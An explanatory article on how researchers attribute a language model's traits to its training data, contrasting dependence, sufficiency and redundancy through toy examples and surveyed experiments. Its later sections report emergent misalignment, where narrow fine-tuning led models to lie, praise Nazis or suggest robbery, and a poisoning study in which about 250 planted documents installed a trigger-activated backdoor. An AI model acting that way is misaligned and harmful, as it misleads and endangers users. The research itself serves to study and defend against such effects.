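# What it means for a model's trait to come from its training data: dependence, sufficiency and redundancy

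## Three claims about where a trait comes from

Training data attribution is the part of machine-learning research that traces a model's behaviour back to its training data. A language model is a program that learns to produce text by predicting the text in a very large collection of documents. Researchers usually ask which of those documents gave the model a trait, such as flattery or a political lean. Saying that a trait "came from" certain documents can mean at least three things, and one of them can be true when another is false.

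Suppose a chatbot answers almost any mention of distress with "your feelings are valid", and its training data include a batch of counselling transcripts. One person says that without those transcripts the chatbot would stop saying it. Another says that the transcripts alone would have taught it the habit. A third says that many other sources in the data would have taught it the habit just as well. The phrase comes from an experiment in *data filtering works a lot worse than you would expect*, in which Rosser and Lee tried to filter the habit out of the training data of Olmo 3, an open language model from the Allen Institute for AI.

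*A Survey of Data Attribution* (Deng, Hu and colleagues, 2025) describes any attribution as linking a behaviour to some part of the training data by a measure of influence. The three people agree about the behaviour and are considering the same transcripts, but they disagree about the measure, that is, about what would have to be true for the habit to "come from" the transcripts.

### Training stages

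Developers train a language model in stages, each with its own data. In pretraining, the model learns to predict the next token (a word or a piece of one) across a huge number of web pages, scientific papers and code. The resulting model can continue a text but doesn't reliably answer questions. Mid-training continues next-token prediction on a much smaller dataset with a lot of mathematics, code and instructions. Supervised fine-tuning (SFT) then trains the model on example prompts and answers, from which it learns to respond consistently as an assistant. Two more stages often follow. Preference tuning, commonly done with direct preference optimization (DPO), pushes the model towards the better of two answers, and reinforcement learning (RL) rewards answers that pass some check.

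The training stages differ enormously in size. *Olmo 3* (Ettinger, Bertsch and colleagues, 2025) reports up to 5.9 trillion tokens of pretraining, 100 billion of mid-training, and about 2.27 million SFT examples for the smaller of its two reasoning models. The mid-training mix is about one fifth mathematics and one fifth code. About 6% of it is instruction data from two older collections, Tülu 3 and Flan, so the model trains on assistant-style answers before SFT begins. The SFT set also reuses prompts from Tülu 3. Deleting the counselling transcripts from the SFT data may therefore leave very similar examples in an earlier stage, so anyone making a claim about "the transcripts" has to specify which stage they mean.

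### Scoring a trait

A trait is a disposition that a model shows across many prompts. Telling one grieving user "your feelings are valid" is not enough to count as a trait. To measure a trait, researchers write a set of test prompts, collect the model's answers, and have a second language model, the judge, grade each answer against a written rubric. The trait score is the average grade.

For each trait, Rosser and Lee wrote 100 test questions and had Claude Sonnet 4.6 grade the answers. Their rubric for this trait runs from −5 to +5. An answer scores +5 if it prominently tells the user that their feelings are valid, +3 if it validates the feelings in other words, 0 if it engages with them neutrally, and −5 if it deals only with the facts of the situation. Researchers can also turn such grades into a rate by reporting the share of answers above a chosen score.

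Judges sometimes grade something other than the trait. In early versions of the test, the mid-trained Olmo 3, which had not yet gone through SFT, lost marks for going off task. Rosser and Lee rewrote the judge's instructions to stop this, but the problem did not go away entirely. In a separate grading of whether answers were usable as an assistant's at all, 14.5% of the mid-trained model's answers passed, compared with 49% after a shortened SFT. A low trait score before SFT can therefore mean that the model lacks the disposition, or only that it is not yet answering questions. If it is not yet answering questions, SFT may raise the score without having taught the trait.

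### The starting model and the procedure

A chatbot trained on counselling transcripts starts as a model that has already processed trillions of tokens, so "the data caused it" is always short for "given this starting model and this training procedure, the data caused it". Hammoudeh and Lowd (2022) note in *Training Data Influence Analysis and Estimation* that a training example's influence can depend on the model's architecture, the training algorithm, the rest of the training set, and even the random seed (the number that fixes the chance elements of a run).

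The starting model matters. When Rosser and Lee applied their SFT to a version of Olmo 3 that had skipped mid-training, the model needed four times as much training to behave as a coherent assistant. Differences from pretraining can also persist through later stages. In *Alignment Pretraining* (2026), models behaved better when their pretraining data included extra synthetic examples of AI systems acting well in high-stakes situations, and the improvement persisted after SFT and DPO.

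The effect of training data also depends on the training that follows it. Sun, Conmy and Engels, in *Where Does Olmo Get Its Values?*, found that the weight of safety-related values in a small Olmo 3 model rose during SFT and fell during DPO, so a researcher who measures after SFT and one who measures after DPO will attribute different effects to the same SFT documents. In *How far does alignment midtraining generalize?*, OpenAI added documents about aligned and misaligned AI systems during mid-training, and further RL outweighed their effect in tests unlike those documents. This need not conflict with *Alignment Pretraining*, where the later stages were SFT and DPO, because a claim that holds under one procedure may fail under the other.

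### The claims in terms of T(S)

T(S) is the trait score of the model produced by training on the set of documents S, with the starting model and the rest of the procedure fixed. The amount of training is part of that procedure, but a smaller S means fewer training steps unless the researchers repeat documents, so they have to say which they did. *Datamodels* (Ilyas, Park and colleagues, 2022) uses closely related notation for image classifiers, with f(x; S) as the outcome of training on S and testing on one input x. T(S) replaces that input with a set of test prompts.

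Let D be the full data of the stage in question and R the documents under suspicion, here the counselling transcripts. The three claims are then:

- Dependence: T(D) is high and T(D without R) is low.
- Sufficiency: T(R) is high.
- Redundancy: D contains separate subsets, with no document in common, and T is high for each of them.

The natural reference point for "low" is T(∅), the score of the starting model with no documents added. *Sufficient and Necessary Explanations (and What Lies in Between)* (2024) also uses a baseline, but for the features of a single input to a trained model. In that paper, a set of features is sufficient if keeping only that set leaves the model's output within a small tolerance of the original, and necessary if removing it brings the output within that tolerance of the baseline. If the same definition is applied to documents, "R is necessary" means the same as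 "the trait depends on R". The analogy is imperfect because changing the documents requires retraining the model, unlike changing the features of an input.

Dependence and sufficiency are closely connected, because training on R alone is the same as removing every other document from the training data. So R is sufficient exactly when a model trained without those other documents still has the trait.

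Checking these definitions directly is expensive for large models because it requires retraining them on many different sets of data. Ilyas and colleagues could train 300,000 small classifiers on random halves of a standard photo collection because each took about 17 seconds. Training the larger Olmo 3 reasoning model took about 56 days on a cluster of 1,024 graphics processors, which Ettinger and colleagues estimate cost $2.75 million. As a result, nobody has T(S) for more than a handful of sets for a large language model. Researchers either repeat one late stage of training on a few well-chosen sets or use influence scores, which estimate a document's effect without retraining.

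### Four documents

As a toy case, suppose the SFT data contain four documents: two counselling transcripts, C1 and C2, and two posts from a support forum, F1 and F2. The trait is present (T = 1) or absent (T = 0). The starting model does not have it, and training produces it if and only if the data include both transcripts or both posts. The table covers every non-empty choice of R.

| Documents R | T(R) | T(D without R) | Necessary? | Sufficient? |
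|---|---|---|---|---|
| Any single document | 0 | 1 | no | no |
| {C1, C2} or {F1, F2} | 1 | 1 | no | yes |
| One transcript and one post, such as {C1, F1} | 0 | 0 | yes | no |
| Any three documents | 1 | 0 | yes | yes |
| All four documents | 1 | 0 | yes | yes |

On these facts, the person who said the transcripts alone would teach the habit is right. The person who pointed to other sources is also right, though there is only one other source here, not a thousand. The person who expected the habit to vanish without the transcripts is wrong, because the two forum posts would still produce it.

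If we delete the forum posts from the example, the trait becomes dependent on the transcripts, even though the transcripts haven't changed. Whether a set is necessary therefore depends on what else is in the data, while T(R) involves only the documents in R.

The row with one transcript and one post is the least intuitive. That pair can never produce the trait, but removing it leaves one document of each kind, which breaks both routes. More generally, if a set produces the trait whatever else is added to it, any necessary set must share at least one document with it. Otherwise, removing the necessary set would leave the sufficient set whole and the trait in place. *Sufficient and Necessary Explanations (and What Lies in Between)* proves the counterpart for input features. The condition about additions holds in the toy case, where extra documents never cancel the trait, but it may not hold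 in actual training. A hundred transcripts of brisk practical advice might well outweigh two that validate feelings, and then T(R) would be high and T(D) low.

In the table, removing any one of the four documents leaves T at 1, so the four individual effects add up to zero, but removing C1 and F1 together takes T from 1 to 0. Something similar happens outside toy cases. The survey by Hammoudeh and Lowd cites several studies in which a group of related training examples had a far larger effect than the sum of its members' separate effects.

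Finding that a subset R of the training data D is both necessary and sufficient for a trait is informative only when R is small relative to D. The full dataset always meets both conditions if the trained model has the trait and the starting model lacked it.

### Rates and random variation

Real trait scores are seldom 0 or 1. Suppose T is the share of answers that validate feelings, and it is 0.1 for the starting model and 0.8 after training on all the data. Training without the transcripts gives 0.5, and training on the transcripts alone gives 0.6. Removing the transcripts therefore lowers T by 0.3, out of the 0.7 that training on all the data added, while training on them alone raises T by 0.5. Both figures are correct answers to "how much of the habit comes from the transcripts?", and they need not be equal.

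A yes-or-no answer then requires a tolerance. With a tolerance of 0.25, the transcripts count as sufficient, since 0.6 is close enough to 0.8, but not as necessary, since 0.5 is too far from 0.1. The tolerance must be less than half the distance between the two reference scores, which is 0.35 here, or a score midway between them would count as both high and low.

The same data can also produce different models, because the documents arrive in random order and a model trained from scratch starts with random weights. Ettinger and colleagues ran mid-training of their larger model twice with different seeds, and the two runs ended 1.3 points apart on their group of mathematics tests. Those tests measure skill rather than a trait, but trait scores can vary by chance too. The test prompts add more noise. A rate of 50% measured on 100 prompts has a standard error of five percentage points. A model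 trained with the transcripts and one trained without them can therefore differ by several points for reasons unrelated to the transcripts.

For this reason T(S) stands for an average over training runs, and each of the three claims is about such averages. An average doesn't show how much the runs vary. Documents that produce the habit at full strength in half of the runs and not at all in the others have the same average as documents that produce it at half strength every time. In *Distributional Training Data Attribution*, Mlodozeniec, Reid and colleagues (2025) therefore study the full distribution of outcomes over runs, and look for training examples that change the distribution even where the average hardly changes.

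An average over runs also describes a training recipe, whereas the three people were arguing about one particular chatbot. *MAGIC* (2025) points out that standard attribution methods predict how a new model would behave on average after retraining, not how this model would have behaved had its data been different. It proposes fixing the randomness so that outputs vary only with the data. When the trait appears in nearly every run, the answer for the average is nearly the same as the answer for the particular chatbot. But if only some runs produce the trait, the transcripts might raise its average and still have made no difference to this chatbot.

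## The removal test: the trait would vanish without these documents

Someone who says the chatbot would stop telling people "your feelings are valid" if the counselling transcripts were removed from its training data is predicting how a second model would behave, one trained the same way on the rest of the data. The direct way to check this claim of dependence is to train that model and give it the same test prompts.

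The removal test is useful because weaker evidence, such as a resemblance between the documents and the model's output, can't show that the documents caused the trait. The transcripts and the chatbot's answers contain the same phrase, but both would also contain it if the chatbot had learned it from forum posts. Comparing the chatbot with a model trained without the transcripts distinguishes the two possibilities. A developer also needs this comparison when deciding whether to delete the transcripts before the next training run.

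The philosopher David Lewis gave this idea its best-known modern form in his 1973 paper "Causation". On his account, an event E depends causally on an event C if E would not have happened had C not happened. Lewis counted this as true if, among the possible worlds without C, the ones most like ours also lack E. For the chatbot, the most similar world without these documents is roughly the one with the same starting model, training procedure and other documents.

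Lewis distinguished causation from dependence. He counted C as a cause of E if a chain of events led from C to E and each event depended on the one before, even if E would have happened without C. He set aside cases in which two events were each enough to produce the effect and had an equal claim to be its cause, because he had no firm intuitions about them. On his account, then, documents are a cause of a trait if removing them would make it vanish, but they may also be a cause if the trait would remain.

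Statisticians use a practical version of the same idea, called case deletion. An analyst refits a regression without one observation and records how far the fitted values move. Cook's distance, which R. Dennis Cook proposed in 1977, summarizes that movement in one number. For ordinary linear regression, a formula gives the refitted result exactly, so deleting each observation in turn takes almost no extra computation. The counterpart for neural networks is the leave-one-out effect, T(D) − T(D without d) for a single document d. Neural networks have no such formula, so measuring this effect directly takes a new training run for every document.

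### The assumption that the set is small

Most work of this kind rests on the belief that researchers can attribute a specific behaviour of a model to a specific set of training examples. *LMD3* (Kirchenbauer, Honke and colleagues, 2024) calls this the "data attribution hypothesis" and adds that it depends on an unstated assumption that the set is small compared with the whole corpus. Without that assumption the hypothesis is nearly trivial, since the full dataset always qualifies.

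Kirchenbauer and colleagues measured how densely the training data cluster around a test question. They mixed copies and paraphrases of 1,000 exam questions into the fine-tuning data of a 7-billion-parameter model, and its accuracy on those questions rose. The relation between density and performance was much weaker in the ordinary pretraining data of another model. Texts with close neighbours in the corpus were slightly easier for that model to predict, but the relation reversed when the researchers estimated density from a random sample of the corpus. Researchers can easily find a small set of responsible documents when they have planted it themselves, but they have to establish case by case whether one exists for a trait that nobody planted.

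### Removing a tenth of the samples

One case concerns attention heads in small language models. An attention head determines how much each earlier token counts when the model processes the current one. An induction head is an attention head that does a kind of copying: if the text contained A followed by B, and A now appears again, the head makes B more likely. In *Mechanistic Data Attribution*, Chen, Luo and Pan (2026) looked for the training samples that drive the formation of induction heads in four models with 14 to 160 million parameters from Pythia, an open family built for research.

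The researchers first located the stretch of training in which a head forms and gave every sample in it an influence score. For the 14-million-parameter model, they scored 1,024,000 samples. They then repeated the training with the gradients of the 100,000 highest-scoring samples masked, so that the model processed those samples but learned nothing from them. They kept the original random seed and data order. The head formed later or more weakly, while masking the same number of randomly chosen samples had a negligible effect. The result held for both kinds of head they tested and at all four model sizes. For one head in the largest model, they masked only 10,000 of 716,800 samples.

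The random control shows that the effect came from which samples were missing, not how many. Many of the high-scoring samples were repetitive text such as XML, LaTeX or strings of garbage, which fits a component that continues repeated patterns. Masking also reduced the models' ability to use earlier text when predicting later text, so it affected what the models could do as well as how their parts scored.

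Chen and colleagues conclude that these samples are necessary for the heads to develop, but their results support a weaker claim, that the timing of a head depends on the samples much more than its existence does. In most cases, the heads ended up about equally strong with or without the high-scoring samples, and an induction head still developed to some extent when they masked 95% of the samples at random. A researcher who measured T halfway through training would therefore be more likely to call the samples necessary than one who measured it later.

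### Removing a subject

In a much larger experiment, the effect of removal lasted. O'Brien, Casper and colleagues (2025), in *Deep Ignorance*, tried to keep models from learning facts about biology that could help someone make a weapon. They trained several 6.9-billion-parameter models from scratch on 550 billion tokens each, some with filtered data and some without. The strict filter dropped any document with at least two terms from a list of technical keywords, which removed 8.42% of the documents in pretraining and 9.36% of those in a shorter final stage. A looser version passed the flagged documents from the final stage to a small classifier, which cleared about half of them.

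A model can score 46% on the standard four-option test by always choosing the longest answer, so O'Brien and colleagues measured knowledge with 868 questions that three other models could not guess from the options alone. For another 1,076 questions, they presented each answer option separately and measured the probability the model assigned to it. The filtered models scored close to chance on these separate-answer questions. On the multiple-choice questions, they scored below the unfiltered model but above models treated after training with a method that suppresses knowledge. The filtered models did no worse than the unfiltered model on unrelated subjects.

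A low score could also mean that a model has the knowledge but doesn't show it. To check, the researchers fine-tuned the models on about 300 million tokens of the kind of text that had been filtered out. Attackers usually need only a few hundred steps to undo safeguards added after training, but the filtered models resisted recovery for up to 10,000. This is good evidence that the knowledge was absent and not just hidden. The models could still reason with the same facts when the prompt supplied them.

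This is probably the most convincing success for the removal test in a language model of this size, but it gives little support to the assumption that the set of documents is small. The researchers removed roughly one document in twelve and deliberately erred on the side of removing too much. Texts about dangerous viruses are also well suited to filtering because they contain recognisable words. A disposition such as validating feelings has no comparable vocabulary, and attempts to filter such traits out of language models have been much less successful.

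### Images that no single source changes

Both experiments removed thousands of documents at once. In *Outputs of generative diffusion models are often unattributable* (*Nature Communications*, 2026), Dai and Gifford instead removed one source at a time, for every source in the data. They studied diffusion models, which generate an image by starting from random noise and removing it step by step.

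Retraining once for every source would have taken far too much compute, so they built a model from which they could remove any one source. It is an ensemble of component diffusion models, each trained on a different part of the data, whose predictions they average at every step. Every source is used to train the same number of components, but no two sources have exactly the same set of components. Switching off all the components trained on one source therefore removes its influence completely and leaves every other source with at least one component.

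With four components and two per source, for example, the ensemble can handle six sources:

| Source | Components trained on it | Components left when A is switched off |
|---|---|---|
| A | 1, 2 | none |
| B | 1, 3 | 3 |
| C | 1, 4 | 4 |
| D | 2, 3 | 3 |
| E | 2, 4 | 4 |
| F | 3, 4 | 3, 4 |

The number of combinations grows very fast with the number of components. Most of the ensembles in an earlier preprint, *Ablation Based Counterfactuals* (Dai and Gifford, 2024), had 22 components, which is enough to give each of 705,432 sources a different combination of eleven.

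If each source is in half of the components, switching one off removes half of the ensemble, including much of what those components learned from other sources. Some of the difference between the two images may therefore be unrelated to the source. This makes a large difference hard to interpret, but a small one is more convincing, because the image stayed nearly the same even though more than the source was removed.

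For each generated image, Dai and Gifford kept the random noise and any prompt fixed and generated the image again without each source in turn. The counterfactual radius is the largest change that any of these removals made:

CR(y) = max over i of distance(y, yᵢ),

where y is the original image and yᵢ is the image without source i. A small radius means that no single source made much difference. They measured distance in two ways, by comparing pixels and by comparing the images' representations in OpenCLIP, a model that captures what an image depicts.

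Dai and Gifford trained 24 ensembles on between 256 and 162,770 images from seven public collections. In 16 of the ensembles a source was a single image, in six it was all the images of one person, and in two all the works of one artist. The average radius (CR) shrank as the number of training images (N) grew, roughly following an inverse power law, CR ∝ N⁻ᵃ, where a is positive. The law fitted the pixel distances well (R² = 0.85) and the OpenCLIP distances less well (R² = 0.59). They call this pattern attribution decay.

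For example, a model trained on 1,336 artworks generated a picture whose nearest training image was *Man in Prayer*, attributed to Robert Campin or Rogier van der Weyden. Without Campin's works, the model produced a clearly different picture. A second model, trained on 50,000 artworks, generated a picture whose nearest match was a view of Castel Gandolfo by Thomas Jones. That picture hardly changed without any of Jones's works. Resemblance suggested a source for both pictures, but only the first depended on the suggested artist's work.

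The decay could be a product of the unusual architecture, since components trained on more data may agree with one another more. Dai and Gifford therefore repeated the test on handwritten digits, using ordinary retraining. They trained one model on 256 images, one on 1,024, and another for each possible removal, for a total of 1,282 models. The radius again fell significantly from the smaller set to the larger. This check covers only a fourfold increase in very small datasets, so most of the evidence for the trend still comes from the ensembles.

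Another possible explanation is that one image is a smaller share of a larger dataset. To test this, they divided the digits into 96 groups and removed one group at a time, so the removed share stayed constant as the training set grew from 256 to 8,192 images. The radius still fell. It also fell when they trained on every image the same number of times, and when the models generated images from text prompts.

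A radius of exactly zero is practically impossible when pixel values vary continuously, because small uncontrolled factors always change something. When pixels were limited to black or white, 14 of 3,731 generated digits had a radius of zero, meaning that removing any single source left every pixel the same.

Dai and Gifford conclude that attributing an output to one unit of data is practically impossible for today's diffusion models. In MIT's *When AI art has no author* (2026), Dai reasons that if the output stays the same without a piece of data, that piece did not affect it, and that if this is true of every piece, it makes little sense to attribute the output to any of them. Lawyers have begun to discuss what this means for copyright.

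The largest of these training sets had fewer than 200,000 images, whereas some commercial models train on about a billion, so applying the result to them is a long extrapolation. There are also exceptions, as Dai and Gifford note that large commercial models produce near copies of a training image at a rate of about one in a million. Nobody has established whether the decay also holds for language models. If it does, it should matter for traits, because a removal that changes none of the answers doesn't change the trait score either.

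### From single sources to groups

Dai's first step is open to objection. In the four-document example, removing any single document leaves the habit in place, so by his reasoning none of them affected the chatbot. Yet removing all four makes the habit disappear. The finding that no single source was needed doesn't imply that the sources had no effect on the output, and Lewis's account doesn't support that inference either.

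Dai and Gifford list as a limitation in the 2024 preprint that they do not remove several sources in combination. The 2026 article also states that it concerns leave-one-out attribution and does not rule out attribution to larger subsets. It mentions the trivial extreme, in which the whole training set counts as one unit and every image can be correctly attributed to it. Dai and Gifford conjecture that single removals fail because the important features occur redundantly throughout the data.

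Their ensemble can't easily settle the matter, because removing two sources can leave too few components. In the four-component example, removing A takes away components 1 and 2, and removing F takes away 3 and 4, so removing both leaves no model. With more components, some usually survive, but if each source occupies half of them, removing two unrelated sources leaves only about a quarter.

A defender of the removal test can reply that it also applies to groups of documents. In a small demonstration in the 2024 preprint, Dai and Gifford treated each of the ten classes in a set of handwritten digits as one source, and did the same with a set of clothing pictures. When they removed a class, either by switching it off or by retraining without it, the models generally produced far fewer images of that class. Pullovers seemed to become more common after retraining without them, which Dai and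 Gifford attributed to the classifier confusing pullovers with other clothes. The sevens as a group clearly matter to a model trained on thousands of digits, even though any single "7" may matter little.

The reply leaves open which group to remove. A dataset of 744 artists has 2⁷⁴⁴ possible groups, so nobody can try them all, and another method has to pick the candidates. Chen and colleagues used influence scores, and O'Brien and colleagues used keywords. *GUDA*, a method presented in 2026 for image generators, works with groups such as an artistic style or a category of object. Retraining without each group usually takes too much computation, so *GUDA* approximates the effect of removal by briefly training the finished model further.

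The test can give a misleading negative result if the group removed is too small, as when a filter finds every transcript but misses the forum posts. Removing too large a group can make the trait vanish even when most of the documents in it were irrelevant. The biology filter, for example, surely caught many documents that taught the models nothing dangerous.

One remedy is to look for the smallest group of documents whose removal eliminates the trait, but several groups may tie for smallest. In the four-document example, removing any one transcript and any one post is enough, so there are four such pairs, and each document belongs to two of them. A search that returned C1 and F1 would have found a way to prevent the habit, but it would give no reason to attribute the habit to those two documents more than to C2 and F2.

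### What takes the documents' place

A removal test has to specify what, if anything, replaces the transcripts. Deleting them without a replacement also shortens the training, and the trait may weaken for that reason alone. Replacing them can keep the number of steps the same, but the choice of replacement can change the result.

O'Brien and colleagues trained every model on 550 billion tokens. Filtering left less data, so the filtered models trained for slightly more than one pass and repeated some documents. With the looser filter, the researchers replaced the removed documents with ones that the keywords had flagged and the classifier had cleared. This kept the share of scientific text about the same and made it less likely that the models lost the dangerous knowledge just because they had trained on less science.

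Another approach is to leave a blank where the removed data was. Chen and colleagues did this by masking gradients. In one of their retraining checks, Dai and Gifford replaced the removed image with an all-black one and kept the starting weights and batch order fixed. The rest of the data then arrives at the same points in both runs. However, the black image may have some effect of its own, because the model still trains on it.

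The content of the replacement matters most when it bears on the trait. Let Q be the documents that fill the gap. The measured effect is then

T(D) − T(D without R, plus Q),

which equals the effect of leaving the gap empty minus whatever Q adds to the trait score. Say that the chatbot validates feelings in 80% of its answers, and in 50% when the developer deletes the transcripts and leaves the gap empty. If transcripts full of brisk practical advice take their place, the rate might fall to 30%. If the replacements come from another counselling service, it might stay at 75%. The same transcripts then account for 30, 50 or 5 percentage points, because each figure compares them with something different.

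Replacing training data doesn't always have the effect researchers expect. O'Brien and colleagues also tried adding biology texts rewritten with false content to the final stage of training, expecting the misinformation to suppress the knowledge more than filtering alone. It did not clearly help, and it often raised the filtered models' test scores. The researchers suspect that the false texts made the models familiar enough with biology to exploit shortcuts in the questions. In a more controlled comparison, Chen and colleagues replaced the influential samples from one short window of training with either random samples or influential samples from other points in training. The induction head developed better with the influential replacements, so it depended on that kind of sample rather than on the particular samples removed.

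In Lewis's terms, these are all worlds without the transcripts, and it isn't obvious which is most like ours. We can usually choose between them based on the practical purpose of the test. For example, a developer who would replace the transcripts with other counselling data should compare the model with one trained on that replacement data.

### How many runs

Chance variation between training runs limits what a removal test can detect. Suppose the trait score varies between runs with a standard deviation of 3 percentage points. The difference between two single runs then has a standard error of 3 × √2, or about 4.2 points, so a true effect of 5 points would be hard to distinguish from noise. With ten runs on each side, the standard error falls to about 1.3 points and the same effect is clear. Removing a single document from a large dataset is likely to have an effect far smaller than 5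 points, so finding no change across a few runs only sets an upper limit on the effect.

Mlodozeniec and colleagues propose three ways to compare the models trained with and without an example: the change in their average output, the change in variance, and how far the whole distribution of outputs has moved. The last two can catch effects that an average hides. In a small regression problem, the most influential example depended on the measure. Removing one training point shifted the average prediction the most, while removing its neighbour shifted the average only modestly but made the predictions vary much more from run to run.

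Chen and colleagues fixed the randomness instead of averaging over it, which makes the comparison cleaner but ties each result to one set of random choices. They found the same pattern at four model sizes, which makes a fluke less likely. In *Deep Ignorance*, O'Brien and colleagues report error bars for repeated attacks on their trained models, but these do not cover variation between pretraining runs.

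## The sufficiency test: these documents alone would produce the trait

A developer can test whether the counselling transcripts alone would teach a chatbot to say "your feelings are valid". She takes the model from before the training stage in question, trains it only on the transcripts, and gives it the test prompts. The transcripts are sufficient if the resulting score, T(R), is well above the starting model's.

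This is a controlled experiment because the developer adds one thing and compares the result with a model that didn't get it. She can add a second control by training another copy on transcripts that cover the same problems but give only practical advice. If that copy doesn't pick up the habit, the validating answers made the difference, rather than the mere discussion of distress. The test often takes little compute because R is usually small.

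The sufficiency test's main advantage over removal is that other sources can't mask the effect. In the four-document example, removing both transcripts changed nothing, but training on them alone shows that they can produce the habit.

### Pearl's two probabilities

In *Probabilities of causation*, the computer scientist Judea Pearl (1999) expressed necessity and sufficiency as probabilities. The probability of necessity (PN) is the probability that the effect would not have happened without the cause, given that both happened. The probability of sufficiency (PS) is the probability that the cause would produce the effect in a case where both are absent. In one example, two perfect marksmen shoot a prisoner on their captain's signal. The first man's shot has a PN of 0, because the second man would have killed the prisoner anyway. It has a PS of 1, because it would have killed the prisoner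 even if the court had not ordered an execution.

Researchers can calculate both from the results of an experiment if they make two assumptions. Let p₁ be the share of training runs that produce the trait when the data include the transcripts, and p₀ the share when they don't. The assumptions are that the researchers choose at random which runs get the transcripts, and that the transcripts never prevent the trait in a run that would otherwise have had it. Then

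PN = (p₁ − p₀) / p₁ and PS = (p₁ − p₀) / (1 − p₀).

Suppose the transcripts produce the trait in 80% of runs when nothing else interferes. The table shows what happens when another factor, independent of the transcripts, also affects the runs.

| Other factor | p₀ | p₁ | PN | PS |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0 | 0.80 | 1 | 0.80 |
| Forum posts that produce the trait by themselves in 90% of runs | 0.90 | 0.98 | 0.08 | 0.80 |
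| A later training stage that erases the trait in 90% of runs | 0 | 0.08 | 1 | 0.08 |

The forum posts reduce PN to 0.08 without changing PS, while the erasing stage reduces PS without changing PN. Pearl proved that, in general, an independent alternative cause doesn't change PS and an independent inhibitor doesn't change PN. This is a good argument for the sufficiency test, because the test's result shouldn't depend on how many other sources would also have produced the trait.

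PN can also be larger than PS in real data. Pearl used figures on leukaemia deaths among children in southern Utah, where fallout had drifted from nuclear tests in Nevada. There were 30 deaths among 69,160 children with high exposure and 16 among 59,026 with low exposure. Under the same two assumptions, PN is about 0.375 and PS about 0.00016. So if a child with high exposure died of leukaemia, the probability that the high exposure was necessary for the death is about 37.5%. High exposure would have killed fewer than two in 10,000 of the children who survived with low exposure.

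### How strong a claim

People who call a set of documents sufficient may be making any of three claims:

- Sufficient alone: T(R) is high, for a stated starting model and procedure.
- Sufficient in a mixture: T is high after training on R together with a stated set of ordinary data, which would not produce the trait by itself.
- Sufficient whatever else is present: T is high after training on R together with any other documents at all.

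No finite number of experiments can establish that a set of documents would produce a trait whatever else is in the training data. For most traits that claim is probably false, because a developer could add a huge set of documents that teach the opposite. It is much easier to show that the documents produce the trait when a model is trained on them alone, but this doesn't imply that they would produce it in a mixture, and real training data are nearly always mixtures.

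### Narrow training and broad misbehaviour

The best-known evidence for sufficiency alone is emergent misalignment, broad bad behaviour that appears after fine-tuning on a narrow set of harmful examples. Jan Betley and colleagues discovered it in 2025 when they fine-tuned OpenAI's GPT-4o on 6,000 requests for Python code, each with an answer that contained a security flaw. The resulting model praised Nazis, lied about facts and gave dangerous medical advice in conversations unrelated to code (Dubiński, Betley and colleagues, *Conditional misalignment*, 2026).

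Wang, Dupré la Tour and colleagues at OpenAI reproduced the effect and extended it to bad advice in *Persona Features Control Emergent Misalignment* (2025). They had GPT-4o write 6,000 questions in each of eight areas, including health, law and car maintenance. For each question, it wrote a correct answer, an obviously wrong one and a subtly wrong one. The researchers fine-tuned GPT-4o on each set of answers and tested it on 44 prompts. Every set of wrong answers caused significant misalignment, and the correct answers did not. For example, a model trained on wrong car advice suggested robbing a bank when they asked it for quick ways to make money.

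The comparison with correct answers rules out the explanation that any fine-tuning would have weakened the model's restraints. Wang and colleagues found much the same effect in a version of GPT-4o without safety training. The bad advice alone was therefore sufficient in two starting models, though the two were closely related.

Results are weaker and less consistent when bad examples are mixed with other data. Wang and colleagues kept the dataset at 6,000 examples and varied the share of bad ones. Mild misalignment appeared at 25% for subtly wrong health advice but only at 75% for insecure code. *Activation Oracles* (2025) fine-tuned two smaller models on three kinds of harmful advice, with ordinary chat making up half of each dataset. Only one of the six resulting models showed significant emergent misalignment, at a rate of 18%.

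Dubiński and colleagues trained GPT-4o on mixtures of insecure code and helpful chat answers. Even when 90% of the data was insecure code, the model gave misaligned answers to the standard test questions less than 0.4% of the time. By that measure, the insecure code was not sufficient to produce misalignment in the mixture. They then added an instruction to format every answer as a Python string, which made the prompts look more like the harmful training examples. With this instruction, 22.3% of answers were misaligned when insecure code made up 20% of the data, and 25.0% when it made up 90%.

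They got a similar result with recipes. In one dataset, 20% of the recipes were for fish dishes with a poisonous ingredient, and the rest were harmless and contained no fish. The fine-tuned GPT-4o never gave a misaligned answer to a general question, but when the user mentioned being bored on a fishing trip, 8.7% of its answers were misaligned. The harmless recipes had confined the misalignment to certain contexts. Whether a set counts as sufficient in a mixture can therefore depend on the test prompts.

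In pretraining, documents can be sufficient even when they make up a much smaller share of the data. In *Poisoning Attacks on LLMs Require a Near-constant Number of Poison Samples*, Souly, Rando and colleagues (2025) planted documents in which gibberish followed a trigger phrase. They trained models with 600 million to 13 billion parameters, giving the larger models more ordinary text. About 250 planted documents were enough to make models of every size produce gibberish after the trigger, but 100 were not. For the largest model, the 250 documents made up only 0.00016% of the training tokens, so the result depended on the number of planted documents and hardly at all on their share of the data.

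This is strong evidence for sufficiency in a mixture, but the behaviour was unusually easy to isolate. Ordinary text contains little or nothing about what should follow an unfamiliar trigger phrase, so it probably does little to counteract the planted documents. By contrast, much of the other data covers the kinds of prompts that elicit a habit such as validating feelings. In a related experiment, where the trigger made a model switch from English to German, Souly and colleagues found that further training on clean text gradually weakened the effect. Planted documents can therefore be sufficient to produce a behaviour in a very large mixture, but later training may undo it.

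### More data, less of the trait

Part of a dataset may produce more of a trait than the whole dataset if the rest of the data weakens that trait. Kowal, Paulo and colleagues report several such cases in *Concept Influence* (2026). Their method estimates how strongly each training example pushes a model along an internal direction associated with a trait, in this case "evil". They fine-tuned Qwen2.5-7B, a small open model from Alibaba, on four datasets in which half of the examples were harmless and half harmful, such as bad medical advice or insecure code. They then ranked the examples by influence and retrained the model on parts of each dataset.

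Removing the highest-ranked examples weakened the trait, and training on only the top 10 to 20% could make it much stronger than training on the full mixture. With insecure code, the full mixture gave an "evil" score of about 1 on a scale from 0 to 100, and the selected examples gave a score about ten times as high. This is presumably in part because the selection removed most of the harmless half of the mixture, which had been suppressing the trait.

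That can't be the whole explanation, because the same thing can happen when every example is harmful. In *The Unequal Influence of Bad Advice*, Paulo, Jaburi and colleagues (2026) fine-tuned the smaller Olmo 3 model, after its SFT stage, on 5,900 examples of bad career advice. About 45% of its answers to the test prompts were then misaligned. Training on a random 5% of the examples, about 295, gave a slightly higher rate. Each result came from 12 training runs with different random choices, so chance is a less likely explanation.

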